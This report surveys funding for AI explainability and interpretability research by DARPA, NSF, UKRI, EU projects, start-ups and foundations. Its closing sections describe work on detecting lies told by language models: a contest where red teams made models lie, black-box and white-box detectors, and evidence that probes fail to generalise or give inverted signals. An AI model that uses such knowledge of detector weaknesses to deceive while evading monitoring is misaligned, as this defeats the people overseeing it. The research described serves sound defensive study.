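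DARPA told universities to expect individual projects worth $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards a year. GovSignals gives a cap of $1.5 million per project for the first cycle, including labour and overheads.

The total budget is much less certain. A press release from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, lists "AI Forge ($40 million)" among the areas of joint interest in the department's agreement with NSF. The release, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, does not give the number of years the sum covers or each agency's share, and joint activities under the agreement depend on available resources. Neither NSF's announcement nor DARPA's programme page gives a total that would confirm the figure.

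If that figure is right, and all the money went to projects at the first-cycle cap, it would pay for 26 projects across the three research areas. DARPA's earlier programme, which covered only explainability, had a budget of $47.4 million for its first three fiscal years.

In August 2026, the portal listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* lists the first cycle as closed and the schedule for the next as forthcoming. In October, DARPA's programme page listed no winners.

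### Britain's call for risky ideas

UKRI links its funding call to the government's Industrial Strategy and AI Opportunities Action Plan, and to its own AI Strategic Framework. Its main argument is that concerns about transparency, safety, bias and accountability have begun to hold back adoption as AI spreads into health care, finance and public decisions. UKRI says explainability could remove some of these barriers and help Britain become an "AI maker rather than AI taker".

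UKRI plans to invest up to £10 million over two years, subject to approval of a full business case. Each project can cost up to £602,500, of which UKRI pays 80%, or £482,000, and the universities cover the rest. The full £10 million would fund 20 projects of the maximum size, or more if applicants ask for less.

The call is for speculative, fundamental research that could greatly improve the explainability of future AI systems. UKRI will not fund incremental work or the continuation of existing projects. It will pay for researchers' time, computing and travel, but not for PhD studentships or any item of equipment worth more than £25,000. Applicants must explain why no other funding route would suit their idea.

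UKRI's call also excludes projects that consist mostly of non-technical research, such as purely social-science, legal, policy or ethical studies. Yet one of the questions UKRI lists for the field is how different audiences understand explanations, and answering it requires studying people. A mainly technical project could include a psychologist and a user study, but a psychologist who wanted to test whether existing explanations work would probably have to apply elsewhere.

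UKRI is unusually open about accepting that projects may fail, since an approach that does not work can still teach other researchers something. It does not expect projects to produce new AI models or companies within two years, or to meet all their goals. It says that making many small grants lets it take far more risk.

To see why, suppose each of 20 projects has a 10% chance of a breakthrough, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, compared with 10% if UKRI put the same money into one large project with the same odds as each small one. The advantage shrinks if the small projects all rely on the same mistaken idea, or if two years and £602,500 are too little to make progress. It also depends on UKRI recognising a success and paying to develop it. Successful teams can apply to UKRI's existing schemes afterwards, but the call reserves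 no money for them.

### Applicants as reviewers

Under ordinary peer review, a funder has to find outside experts to assess each proposal. UKRI will instead use *distributed peer review*, in which the applicants do the assessing:

1. Each team nominates one or two of its members as reviewers. UKRI rejects any application that names nobody.
2. After the deadline of 20 October 2026, an algorithm assigns about eight proposals to each team. A single reviewer reads all eight, while two reviewers read four each.
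3. The reviewers score the proposals and write feedback. They have three weeks for each assigned review and have to keep November free.
4. If a team misses the review deadline, UKRI automatically rejects its own proposal, except in extenuating circumstances.
5. UKRI ranks the applications using up to eight reviews of each. Applicants get no chance to reply to criticism, and no panel meets to discuss the proposals.
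6. UKRI makes the final decision and may depart from the ranking to get a balanced set of projects.

Successful projects have to start on 1 February 2027. The system helps UKRI keep to this schedule because every extra application brings extra reviewers. A hundred applications would need up to 800 reviews, and the teams that applied would write them.

Applicants who review each other's applications could mark down their rivals. To prevent this, UKRI says it will use separate pools of reviewers, so that a reviewer's scores don't affect the ranking of her own application. In a simple version, the funder would split the applications into two groups, have the applicants in each group review the other group's applications, and rank the groups separately, so that no one would score a direct competitor.

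Even with separate pools, reviewers may prefer safe proposals. For example, eight reviewers might each give a sensible but unexciting project 7 out of 10, while four of them give a stranger project 10 and the other four give it 3. If UKRI ranks by average score, the sensible project wins by 7 to 6.5, although half the reviewers gave the other full marks. A panel might have discussed the disagreement, but here the stranger project could be funded only if UKRI used its right to balance the final selection.

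The assessment criteria also favour both risk and caution. Reviewers have to consider whether a project is "suitably risky", but also whether it is feasible and has a comprehensive plan with milestones. UKRI's metascience team, which studies how research funding works, will evaluate the process. A useful evaluation would examine the projects reviewers disagreed about, as well as the speed of decisions.

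### Who chooses, and what counts as success

AI Forge gives more influence to the people who might use the research. An intelligence agency's chief AI officer is likely to know of failures she cannot currently investigate, which a university researcher may never have seen. However, the agenda reflects the needs of those invited, and none of the five interpretability challenges mentions a patient or a loan applicant who wants to contest a decision. UKRI's call allows such projects but does not require them, and 20 unrelated ideas may leave important questions unanswered.

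The funders also expect different things from their projects. DARPA says AI Forge is meant to test whether shared early-stage research can speed up the adoption of AI by companies and federal agencies. The first visible test of a project will be the demonstration to the Governing Council after 12 months. Some supporters also want alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, to reach government and military use. They reposted the launch letter as *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers.

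Adoption is a risky measure of success for explainability research, because a good explanation will sometimes lead an agency to reject a system, and that would count as a failure. In its report, DARPA does ask for verified explanations and informed decisions, so the outcome will depend on whether the council gives those more weight than an impressive demonstration.

UKRI has the opposite problem. If failure is acceptable, it is hard to tell a bold project that failed for interesting reasons from a weak one. UKRI plans a survey three months after the projects start and a report at the end of each year. The survey and reports will be most useful to other researchers if the teams describe what did not work in enough detail that others can avoid trying it.

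### Would companies do the research anyway?

DARPA and NSF justify AI Forge partly by market failure, the idea that companies on their own will spend too little on something valuable. According to DARPA's report, the problems it lists lack immediate commercial payoff and so remain "underfunded and under-explored". There is a general economic reason to expect this, since a company that publishes a better way to explain neural networks pays for the research while its competitors can use the results for free. The company also does not bear all the harm from an unexplained error if the victim is a soldier or a patient.

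The main reply to arguments for public funding is that companies already do this research. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, argues for more public funding but credits the companies behind the most advanced AI systems with several new results. The memo also warns that leaders will not adopt AI systems that behave unpredictably, and UKRI expects explainability to create new markets. If these arguments for public funding are right, explanations help companies sell AI, which gives companies a commercial reason to pay for the research themselves.

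Whether governments will pay for explainability research depends on who benefits. The case for public money looks strongest for DARPA's black-box challenge, because a vendor has little reason to develop a tool that lets customers prove its agent caused an accident, and a customer without access to the model may be unable to develop one. The case is weaker for research on the internals of large language models, because AI companies own the best models and already employ people to study them. Universities can still study these models independently if they get enough access.

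The memo also argues that the research is urgent. It cites a company's projection that it could take five to ten years to reliably understand the internals of models, and a forecast that AI with human-level general abilities could arrive as early as 2027. If both were right, companies would be deploying very capable systems long before anyone understood them. That would be a good reason to want faster progress, but it does not show that public grants would speed it up much. The memo also quotes a call from AI companies for more investment in "basic science", although companies have an interest in someone else paying for it.

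DARPA offers little evidence that the research is underfunded. Its report does not estimate what companies spend. DARPA says on its programme page that nearly 130 responses to its request for information validate an "urgent, nationwide demand", but universities tend to respond when a funder has money to offer. The responses show that many institutions want to do the work, but not that companies have neglected it.

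The consensus at the January workshop is better evidence, because the companies know what they are not working on, but they also stand to gain from the programme. DARPA tells them that AI Forge will let them draw on the country's best university researchers for pre-competitive problems. A stricter test would be whether a company was likely to do the same work without public money, judged project by project. UKRI asks applicants only why other funding routes would not suit them.

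### What the Federation of American Scientists asked for

The Federation of American Scientists memo made three recommendations to the US government, and AI Forge meets parts of two.

The first was to invest in basic interpretability research through agencies such as DARPA and NSF. AI Forge does this, although interpretability shares the programme with two other topics and no project had been announced by October 2026. The memo also recommended that the National AI R&D Strategic Plan name interpretability as a strategic priority. The AI Action Plan is a separate document, so its clause does not fulfil this request, even if it has a similar effect on DARPA and NSF. The memo suggested several ways to pay for research besides grants, including prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments, in which the government promises to buy a product if somebody develops it. AI Forge relies on research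 contracts with universities.

The second recommendation was for agencies to sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organisations. These partners would attack AI systems to find weaknesses that matter for national security, then use interpretability methods to help fix them. AI Forge brings the companies and agencies together but awards its contracts to universities. Independent interpretability organisations can take part only as partners, with Riverside Research's approval.

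The third recommendation was for agencies to favour interpretable AI when they buy systems for high-stakes uses. AI Forge funds research and does not change purchasing rules. Yet this recommendation would address the market failure most directly, because it would give companies a commercial reason to make their systems easier to understand. The memo suggests counting a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost. Suppose an opaque system costs $10 million and a more interpretable one costs $11 million. If the agency adds $2 million to the first bid for the risk of failures it cannot diagnose, the second becomes cheaper. That $2 million would be hard to justify. The memo accepts that agencies would first need a way to rank systems by interpretability, which is currently hard to produce.

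## Where has public money for trustworthy and collaborative AI gone?

The European Union has already funded the kind of research that AI Forge and UKRI's 2026 call are only starting to support. Its grants have paid for papers, software, training courses and experiments with professionals such as air traffic controllers. The projects' own accounts contain much less evidence that explanations helped anyone make better decisions.

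Most of this money came from Horizon 2020, the EU's main research programme from 2014 to 2020. CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, publishes calls for proposals, project objectives and progress reports, so readers can often compare what a project team promised with what it reported. However, the teams write the reports themselves.

### A network for human-AI collaboration

In July 2019 the European Commission opened a call for networks of leading AI research centres. The French Ministry of Education's *Programme de travail ICT 2018-2020 intégrant les appels 2019/2020* lists €48 million for the networks and €2 million for coordinating them. The call text, CORDIS's *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*, provided for up to four networks and suggested a grant of up to €12 million for each. It named four broad areas of technology, with explainable AI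 as one of several examples in the first. Applicants could choose one or more areas, so a network on robotics could win without studying explanations.

The call funded HumanE-AI-Net, which works on collaboration between people and AI. Ideal-ist also lists TAILOR, ELISE, AI4Media and VISION as funded projects. According to CORDIS's *Początek nowej ery współpracy człowieka i sztucznej inteligencji*, the EU contributed €11,996,875 to HumanE-AI-Net, almost 99% of its total cost, for the four years to August 2024. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence coordinated the network, and CORDIS's *Making artificial intelligence human-centric* lists 59 other participants. An equal split would have given each organisation about €50,000 a year, which could help research groups work together but would not pay for a large team at each one.

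The network spent much of its effort on "micro-projects", in which two or more partners worked together for one to four months to produce an output such as a paper, dataset or demonstration. According to CORDIS, the partners started nearly 70 micro-projects and published 82 papers in the first 18 months. They also taught 110 students on a four-day course. These are reasonable results for a call meant to connect researchers. But the network encouraged partners to bring their other work into the micro-projects, so the papers can't be credited entirely to the grant.

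Some micro-projects produced practical tools. CORDIS's *Establishing a new era in human-AI collaboration* describes glasses that show a surgeon images of a pancreatic tumour and the surrounding tissue during an operation. CORDIS does not report whether surgeons who wore the glasses operated better than those who did not. Other teams worked on air-quality analysis and on a chatbot to help migrants with official forms. The network also helped launch an annual conference on human-AI collaboration, which continued after the grant ended.

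HumanE-AI-Net also changed its definition of explainability. In its updated research agenda, the project favoured systems that people "feel they understand and are comfortable trusting" over systems that only meet a technical specification. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation would meet this definition more easily than an accurate one that made people uneasy.

### From promise to result in air traffic control

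The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the EU partnership for research on air traffic management (ATM), funded MAHALO, a smaller project that tested explanations directly on professionals. Of the topics in SESAR's call listed on CORDIS, the closest to MAHALO's work is *Digitalisation and Automation principles for ATM*. According to the call, controllers might not accept or trust a system if they could not understand the reasons for its behaviour, which would cancel out the benefits of automation. Projects on transparency had to identify what information controllers needed, then develop machine-learning methods to provide it. They could use explainable AI methods but did not have to. A sister topic, *Cognitive Support*, raised nearly the opposite concern, that controllers working with advanced automation might become complacent or lose their skills.

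MAHALO compared two ways to make automation acceptable. Suppose two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. One controller would normally turn the first slightly to the left, but the software recommends turning the second to the right. The developers could make the software's advice more like the controller's own solution, which MAHALO called *conformance*, or keep the advice and show the reasons for it, which it called *transparency*.

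The main experiment varied the model behind the advice and the way the advice was displayed. The advice came from a model of the individual controller, of the group's average behaviour or of the optimal solution. The display showed a plain line for the recommended route, a diagram of the possible solutions, or the diagram with a written explanation. Each controller experienced different versions, so the researchers could compare the same person's responses across them.

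The table compares the four promises in MAHALO's objective (CORDIS, *Ein intelligentes neues System zur Unterstützung der Luftverkehrskontrolle*) with the final report (CORDIS, *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*).

| Promised | Reported |
|---|---|
| A machine-learning system tuned to each controller, using her decisions, eye movements and physiological data | A working prototype. Machine learning produced the group and optimal models, but the team built the personal models for the main experiment by a "synthetic approach" |
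| A display that shows the system's reasons | Three displays with different amounts of explanation |
| Simulations to measure how conformance, transparency and traffic complexity affect understanding, trust, acceptance, workload and performance | Simulations with controllers. Conformance had mixed effects and transparency had no strong effect. The final research question left out traffic complexity |
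| A framework for designing future AI systems, including for abnormal conditions | Design guidelines, and a white paper written with another project |

MAHALO built and tested most of what it had promised, but the result for explanations was disappointing. Showing controllers more of the system's reasoning had "no strong effect" on how they responded to its advice. Controllers often responded better to personalised advice, but in some cases they preferred the group or optimal solution. The final report gives no figures for the size of these effects or for how well the controllers resolved the conflicts.

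The researchers also split the controllers into two groups by whether they normally kept aircraft about as far apart as the optimal model did. Among those who did, opinions of the model's advice stayed the same or improved as the display explained more, and this group accepted the advice more than the other did. Explanations may therefore have helped mainly when the controller already shared the software's goal. But differences between subgroups often arise by chance, so another experiment would have to confirm this one.

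The final report also questions the assumption behind the research, because a good explanation should make controllers less willing to accept bad advice. An average acceptance rate can hide this effect. If half the advice were bad, and explanations raised acceptance of good advice from 70% to 80% and cut acceptance of bad advice from 40% to 30%, overall acceptance would stay at 55% even though controllers were making better decisions. MAHALO's researchers raised the case of bad advice only as a thought experiment, so their results do not show whether explanations helped controllers accept good advice and reject bad advice.

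The summary from the funder, SESAR Joint Undertaking, is more positive. It lists a "reduction in perceived workload" among the project's benefits and reports that conformance had statistically significant effects. It acknowledges that the interaction between conformance and transparency was not significant, but says "data trends" suggested one. It does not mention that transparency alone had no strong effect. An official who read only this summary could easily conclude that explanations had worked.

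CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, an article based on an interview with the project's coordinator, adds that controllers were open to using the system but reluctant to act on its advice without checking it first. That reluctance is a problem for developers who want more automation, but it is probably good for passengers, at least until the software is accurate enough to meet aviation's safety standards. The coordinator says today's AI models do not meet them.

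TAPAS, another EU project on air traffic, also used its experiments to write principles for transparency, according to CORDIS. SESAR had asked for principles, so both projects met the terms of the call. But if explanations have little effect on controllers, advice on how to design them is less useful.

### Explanations on the factory floor

XMANAI's main purpose was explainability, so its cost is easier to interpret. *eXplainable AI in Manufacturing* (Sesana, 2023) gives its total funding as €5,998,902.50 for 15 organisations over 42 months from November 2020. The money paid for a software platform that helps manufacturers prepare data, train models and explain the results. CORDIS lists a catalogue of models, several conference papers and two releases of XMANAI's main components.

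The project tried the platform with four companies. Perakis, Rodriguez and Lampathaki, in *An Explainable & Secure Artificial Intelligence platform for the manufacturing industry*, describe the results:

- **Ford** wanted to predict stoppages and poor performance at its engine plant in Valencia, which makes 25 types of engine. The platform used LIME to show engineers which parts of the line influenced a prediction. The first results were "promising" and improved the engineers' trust.
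- **Whirlpool** wanted to forecast direct sales to consumers. Its tools included SHAP, counterfactuals and a test that shuffles one feature at a time to see how much the forecast suffers. Users reported a meaningful improvement in the forecasts, but Whirlpool had no separate baseline for direct sales to compare them with.
- **CNH**, a machinery manufacturer, wanted to find out why a machine had stopped. In simulated breakdowns, workers and the system shared a high proportion of relevant information. Production managers' trust in the predictions was "medium", at a plant that had previously used no AI for the task.
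- **Unimetrik**, a measurement company, wanted to know which scanner settings caused errors. The platform explained the predicted error separately for each of the three dimensions.

These trials show that companies can apply existing explanation methods to industrial data, but not how much the explanations helped. Whirlpool's forecasts, for example, may have improved because the new model was more accurate, not because of SHAP. Perakis and colleagues describe no comparison of the same forecasts with and without explanations.

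The greater trust at Ford does not fill that gap. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Black box AI* reports one partner's view at the end of the project that one of the most important findings was that the platform gave companies access to AI and could work with their existing systems through open interfaces. This would be useful to a manufacturer, but it is a finding about software compatibility.

XMANAI's team had set a more ambitious goal in its reports to the EU. In CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the 18 months to April 2023, the team hoped that people and AI would work together "in optimal complementarity". The factory trials could establish this only by measuring how people and the AI performed separately and together.

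The EU has continued to fund similar work under Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020. CORDIS's *Hybrid Human-AI Decision Support for Enhanced Human Empowerment in Dynamic Situations* describes HumAIne, a project that started in October 2023 to build a platform for human-AI collaboration in several industries. Its planned products include explanation methods and benchmarks for human-AI systems. If the benchmarks measure people's decisions as well as the software, they would fill a gap that XMANAI left.

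### Evolving a formula people can read

TRUST-AI took a different approach from XMANAI. In CORDIS's *Building solutions together with artificial intelligence*, the project's team criticised adding local explanations to powerful black-box models and promised an "equally powerful, yet fully explainable model".

TRUST-AI searches for a formula. To predict a building's energy use, for example, the software might find

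$$\text{energy} = a \times \text{floor area} + b \times \max(0,\; 18 - \text{outdoor temperature})$$

where $a$ and $b$ are numbers that fit the data. Ordinary training would only adjust $a$ and $b$. TRUST-AI also has to discover the form of the equation, including the fact that heating matters only below 18 degrees. It does this by *genetic programming*, which starts with many candidate formulas, keeps those that perform best, and combines and alters them to make new ones. The search rewards short formulas as well as accurate ones. An expert can then edit the result, perhaps to remove a term that makes no physical sense.

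This project is a good test of whether a model has to be less accurate to be understandable. In its first two years, to September 2022, the project built a prototype and applied it to the treatment of a rare tumour, deliveries for online shops, and energy use. It was also comparing its formulas with neural networks. The report for those years, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, calls the results "promising" but gives no accuracy figures, so it does not show that the formulas were as accurate as the neural networks.

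A formula's length is also an imperfect measure of how easy it is to understand. A doctor may find a long sum of familiar risk factors easier to follow than a short formula that divides one measurement by the square of another. TRUST-AI would need user studies to show that experts understand its models and that the experts' edits improve predictions on new cases.

### American money for AI in general

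NSF spends on a much larger scale, but its headline figure covers far more than explainability. NSF says on its *Super Intelligence* page that it invests over $700 million a year in AI. This includes basic research, the use of AI in other sciences and studies of AI's economic and social effects. NSF says it also supports national AI research institutes, shared computing resources and workforce training.

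DARPA has started another programme in which explanations serve a wider goal. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reports that the agency invited proposals in February 2026 for CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering). CLARA is meant to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, which derives conclusions from explicit rules in steps that a person or a program can check. DARPA says companies usually add reasoning tools to a language model as an afterthought, which gives weak assurance that the system will behave correctly.

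Suppose a system controls the gate of a military base. A neural network reads a lorry's number plate, and a reasoning component applies the rule that lorries with a valid permit may enter before 8 a.m. The reasoning component can prove that its decision follows from the rule and the network's reading of the plate, but not that the reading is correct. CLARA's success will therefore depend on how closely its researchers can integrate the two parts, and on how much of the system still relies on a network that nobody can explain.

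### Announced and awarded

The table lists these grants alongside the programmes that DARPA and UKRI run specifically on explainability or interpretability. It leaves out NSF's annual figure because that covers all AI research.

| Programme or project | Purpose | Period | Announced or budgeted | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA XAI | Explainable AI | Fiscal 2017–2019 | $47.4 million | – |
| EU networks of AI excellence centres | AI research, with explainability as one option | 2019 call | €50 million | – |
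| HumanE-AI-Net (one of these networks) | Human-AI collaboration | Sept 2020 – Aug 2024 | – | €11,996,875 |
| XMANAI | Explainable AI in manufacturing | Nov 2020 – Apr 2024 | – | €5,998,902.50 |
| EU staff exchange on AI for digital health | Explainable, fair and private AI | 2022 call | – | €892,400 |
| AI Forge | Interpretability, control and robustness | Not stated | $40 million | None announced by October 2026 |
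| UKRI's 2026 call | Explainable AI | Two years from February 2027 | Up to £10 million | None announced by October 2026 |

None of these figures shows how much a project actually spent. EU grants reimburse eligible costs up to a maximum, so a project that hires fewer people than planned may receive less than its award. The announced sums are even less certain, since a funder can reject weak proposals or change its budget.

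### Why nobody can give a total for explainability

The three European awards in the table's last column total €18.9 million. Only XMANAI was mainly about explainability, so a strict count of explainability funding would include just its €6.0 million, about a third of the total.

Dividing the mixed grants would not solve the problem. The staff exchange aims to make AI explainable, fair and protective of privacy. An accountant could assign a third of the money to each goal, but the researchers might spend most of their time on privacy. Choosing a fraction is even harder for HumanE-AI-Net, because a project on surgical glasses or air pollution may involve explanations only incidentally.

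Funders rarely budget separately for explainability. The EU's €50 million call paid for "AI excellence", and NSF's $700 million pays for AI in general. In Britain, *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) reported a sum six times as large as UKRI's explainability call. This total does not show how much of the money, if any, will pay for research on explanations.

Searching project titles for words such as "trust" does not help much. TRUST-AI builds models that people can read. AI4TRUST, another EU project, built a platform to estimate whether claims and images in the media are trustworthy, according to CORDIS. Its researchers considered explainability, but the "trust" in its name refers mainly to trust in the news. Searching for "explainable" would avoid this confusion but miss projects that describe the same work as transparency, as MAHALO often did.

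The official categories can be a worse guide to a project's subject than its title. CORDIS uses language software to help assign projects to fields of science, and it files HumanE-AI-Net under "revolutions", a branch of political science, and "ecosystems", a branch of biology. The software probably misinterpreted the phrases "AI revolution" and "innovation ecosystem" in the project's description. A count of AI spending by these categories would miss this €12 million project.

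The same grant can also appear in several databases. The Finnish database Forskning.fi lists the EU-funded staff exchange as *Human-guided collaborative multi-objective design of explainable, fair and privacy-preserving AI*, and Central European University has its own entry for HumanE-AI-Net. Adding national and university records to the EU's would count some of the money twice.

A recent change in terminology in the United States will make counting even harder. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to use the term "super intelligence", and NSF is replacing "AI" with it in its public communications. A search for "AI" will therefore find fewer of NSF's newer pages, though the new name does not show that NSF has changed what it funds. For now, the "SI" funding link on NSF's website still searches for "artificial intelligence".

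The most reliable method would be to read each project's work plan and count the staff time assigned to explainability. This would be possible for a sample of EU grants, because EU projects already divide their work into numbered packages. Researchers would still have to decide what counts, for example whether to include MAHALO's work on imitating controllers or only its work on explaining the advice.

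## What do companies, foundations and investors pay for?

Private funders pay mostly for research on large language models, especially on what happens inside them. AI companies want to understand and control the models they sell. Foundations worry that capable models will deceive people, and investors are betting that other businesses will pay for tools to inspect and edit models. The amounts are hard to establish because companies rarely disclose their spending and foundations usually count interpretability as part of AI safety.

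### AI companies

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all publish research on the internals of language models, so outsiders can see much of what their interpretability researchers study. The companies mostly do not disclose what this research costs. Published papers are a poor guide to the cost because their authors may also work on other things or for other organisations, and the computing may cost more than the staff. Outsiders also cannot check how much the companies already spend on the problems they helped to choose for AI Forge.

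Outsiders also know little about how companies use the research. A company can publish a paper on a lie detector without telling customers whether it runs one on its products. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the Deception Team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, calls on AI companies to explain how they currently detect deception, both during training and after release.

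### What investors are buying

Goodfire is a start-up that sells interpretability tools. Its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among several investors in a round that closed less than a year after the company was founded. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a later round that raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Torrence's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B* puts the company's total funding at $209 million.

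The valuation is the price investors put on the whole company, not money it has received. If it includes the new $150 million, the investors who provided that money bought 12% of Goodfire. Only part of the $209 million can go to research, because it also has to cover sales, security and other business expenses.

Goodfire sells a platform for studying a model's internals, changing its behaviour and monitoring it in use. If a bank's chatbot sometimes invents fees, for example, engineers could look for internal activity that tends to accompany the invented answers, then train the model to avoid it or set up an alert for when it appears. Goodfire says it used interpretability to halve one language model's hallucinations, or made-up statements. It also works with scientific partners, including the Mayo Clinic, to extract knowledge from models trained on biological data.

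In both cases the buyer builds or studies models. The bank's customer might get a more accurate answer, but Goodfire isn't selling her an explanation of why the bank charged her.

### What foundations are funding

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest of these foundations by a wide margin. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. These figures cover technical AI safety, security and efforts to bring more people into the field. They do not show how much went to interpretability.

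Individual grants show more specifically what the foundation funds. Open Philanthropy (2024) recommended $1,095,017 over two years for David Bau's research on language models at Northeastern University. It also recommended $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger to do interpretability research, write course materials and run a mentorship programme. Two more grants appear in a third-party copy of the foundation's records, Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026): $743,500 for Christopher Potts's interpretability research at Stanford and, in a separate entry, $1 million for a Harvard project that also covers controllability and safety. These four examples add up to about $3.6 million, but they are not a complete list of the foundation's grants.

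In 2025 Open Philanthropy also planned to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 areas of safety research. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) put seven of these areas under "model transparency" but did not divide the money among them. It acknowledged that real-world applications of interpretability had been limited and that interpretability methods had seldom beaten black-box ones. The foundation was therefore especially keen to fund practical uses.

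Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, has a narrower aim. It wants methods that detect when a language model deceives people, and methods that steer it away from doing so. Its 2026 interpretability call offers $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years. The foundation defines deception as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. Its broad list of examples includes false confidence, flattery at the expense of truth, and tampering with evidence. Eric Schmidt is also an investor in Goodfire.

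To succeed under the call, a tool has to beat methods that work without access to the model's weights, because otherwise there is no proof that looking inside the model helped. The foundation also wants to hear about cases where the simpler methods consistently win. Requiring this comparison makes the call's standard stricter than that of most of the public programmes.

Schmidt Sciences describes the call as a pilot that could lead to a much larger investment. It planned to notify applicants in summer 2026 but had announced no awards by early October. Its wider programme on trustworthy AI offers larger grants, with an upper tier of $1 million to $5 million or more, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. That programme covers the prediction, measurement and oversight of AI risks, so its budget can't be counted as interpretability funding either.

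### How the sums compare

The fairest comparison with public money is between individual research projects.

| Source of money | Amount per project | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge, first cycle | Up to $1.5 million | 12 months | No awards announced |
| UKRI's 2026 call | Up to £482,000 from UKRI | Two years | No awards announced |
| Schmidt Sciences' interpretability call | $300,000 to $1 million | One to three years | No awards announced |
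| Open Philanthropy, Northeastern | $1,095,017 | Two years | Grant recommended |
| Open Philanthropy, Harvard | $1 million | Two years | Grant recommended |

Foundation grants are therefore about the same size as public ones. The Northeastern grant is worth almost $550,000 a year, roughly a third of what AI Forge could pay for a one-year project. Schmidt Sciences limits indirect costs, such as university administration, to 10%, so most of its money should reach the research.

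Nobody can make a similar comparison with spending on AI capabilities. A company's data-centre budget pays for serving customers as well as for research, so comparing it with a university grant would reveal little about priorities. It would be more useful to compare the staff and computing that a company devotes to explaining its models with those it devotes to making them more capable. Even those figures would overlap, because training a model to hallucinate less both applies interpretability and improves the product.

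### A contest to catch models lying

Schmidt Sciences has also paid for a contest in detecting lies told by language models. *Red teams* made models lie and recorded the results, and *blue teams* built software to tell the lies from honest statements. Cadenza Labs, a research group, ran the contest with the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service at Northeastern University that lets researchers study large models remotely. The organisers wanted to know which methods detect lies best and how much it helps to have access to a model's internals.

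Each red team could earn $25,000 and up to $2,000 in computing for producing lies, according to Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) lists nine red teams and a $50,000 prize pool for the blue teams, which try to catch the lies. If all nine red teams earned the maximum, they would have received $243,000 in money and computing, almost five times the blue teams' prize pool. Spending this much on the lies is sensible because good test data is scarce and other researchers can use it after the contest.

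In the contest, a model counts as lying if it states something it believes to be false. The organisers infer what a model believes from the answers it gives consistently when under no pressure to lie. For example, if a model repeatedly names Tegucigalpa as the capital of Honduras but names another city when told to deceive, the second answer is a lie.

Blue teams competed in two tracks. A *black-box* detector could read the conversation, question the suspect model and use a smaller, trusted model as a judge. A *white-box* detector could also use the suspect model's internal activity, for example with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern in that activity.

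The organisers kept the final test data secret. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* explains that this forces blue teams to find deception they do not know about in advance. If the data were not secret, a team that knew the lies were about capital cities could build a detector that recognises only wrong capitals and present it as a general lie detector.

Experiments by Anthropic show how large this problem can be. The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Training raised the score from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie, but on kinds left out of the training it reached only about 0.70 to 0.75. Reporting only the 0.95 would greatly overstate how well the detector would do against a new form of deception.

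### What the early scores show

The only detailed results so far come from a competitor, the research organisation EleutherAI (2026). It led both tracks for most of July before another team, SAIN, overtook it on the last day. Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted a detector. The scores below are for validation data, which teams could not see but could test against repeatedly. When EleutherAI published its account, the organisers had not announced the final placings, which are based on data no team could test against.

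| Average over the validation data | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| Best detector supplied by the organisers, AUROC | 0.758 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI, AUROC | 0.926 | 0.945 |
| SAIN, AUROC | about 0.95 | about 0.97 |
| EleutherAI, balanced accuracy | 0.832 | 0.890 |

Access to model internals raised each team's AUROC by only about 0.02. The benefit looks larger in balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared), which rose by almost six percentage points for EleutherAI. But EleutherAI's white-box detector was mostly its black-box detector with extra signals added. It used a probe only when a conversation involved software tools and the judge found no factual claim to check.

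EleutherAI had good reason to be cautious with probes. After the contest, it tested five on a wider collection of lies, and each gave significantly higher suspicion scores to honest statements than to lies in at least one dataset. A probe may pick up something, such as a theatrical tone, that goes with lying in one setting and with honesty in another.

The black-box scores need just as much care. EleutherAI gave judges 120 trivia questions, each with the same reply from the suspect model, an apology for not knowing the answer. The suspect could in fact answer half of the questions. The replies could not reveal which half, yet three judges scored between 0.66 and 0.76. They seem to have guessed from which questions they could answer themselves, since models train on much of the same text. Judges like these may do well on trivia but fail when the suspect can answer questions that they can't.

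A win on the hidden data would show that a detector works on lies its makers had not seen, which is more than most earlier research has shown. If a white-box detector, which reads the model's internals, won by a clear margin, that would also be good evidence that the internals contain useful information missing from the conversation. It would not show that anyone understands the model, because a probe can give a statement a suspicion score of 0.9 without explaining why the model lied.

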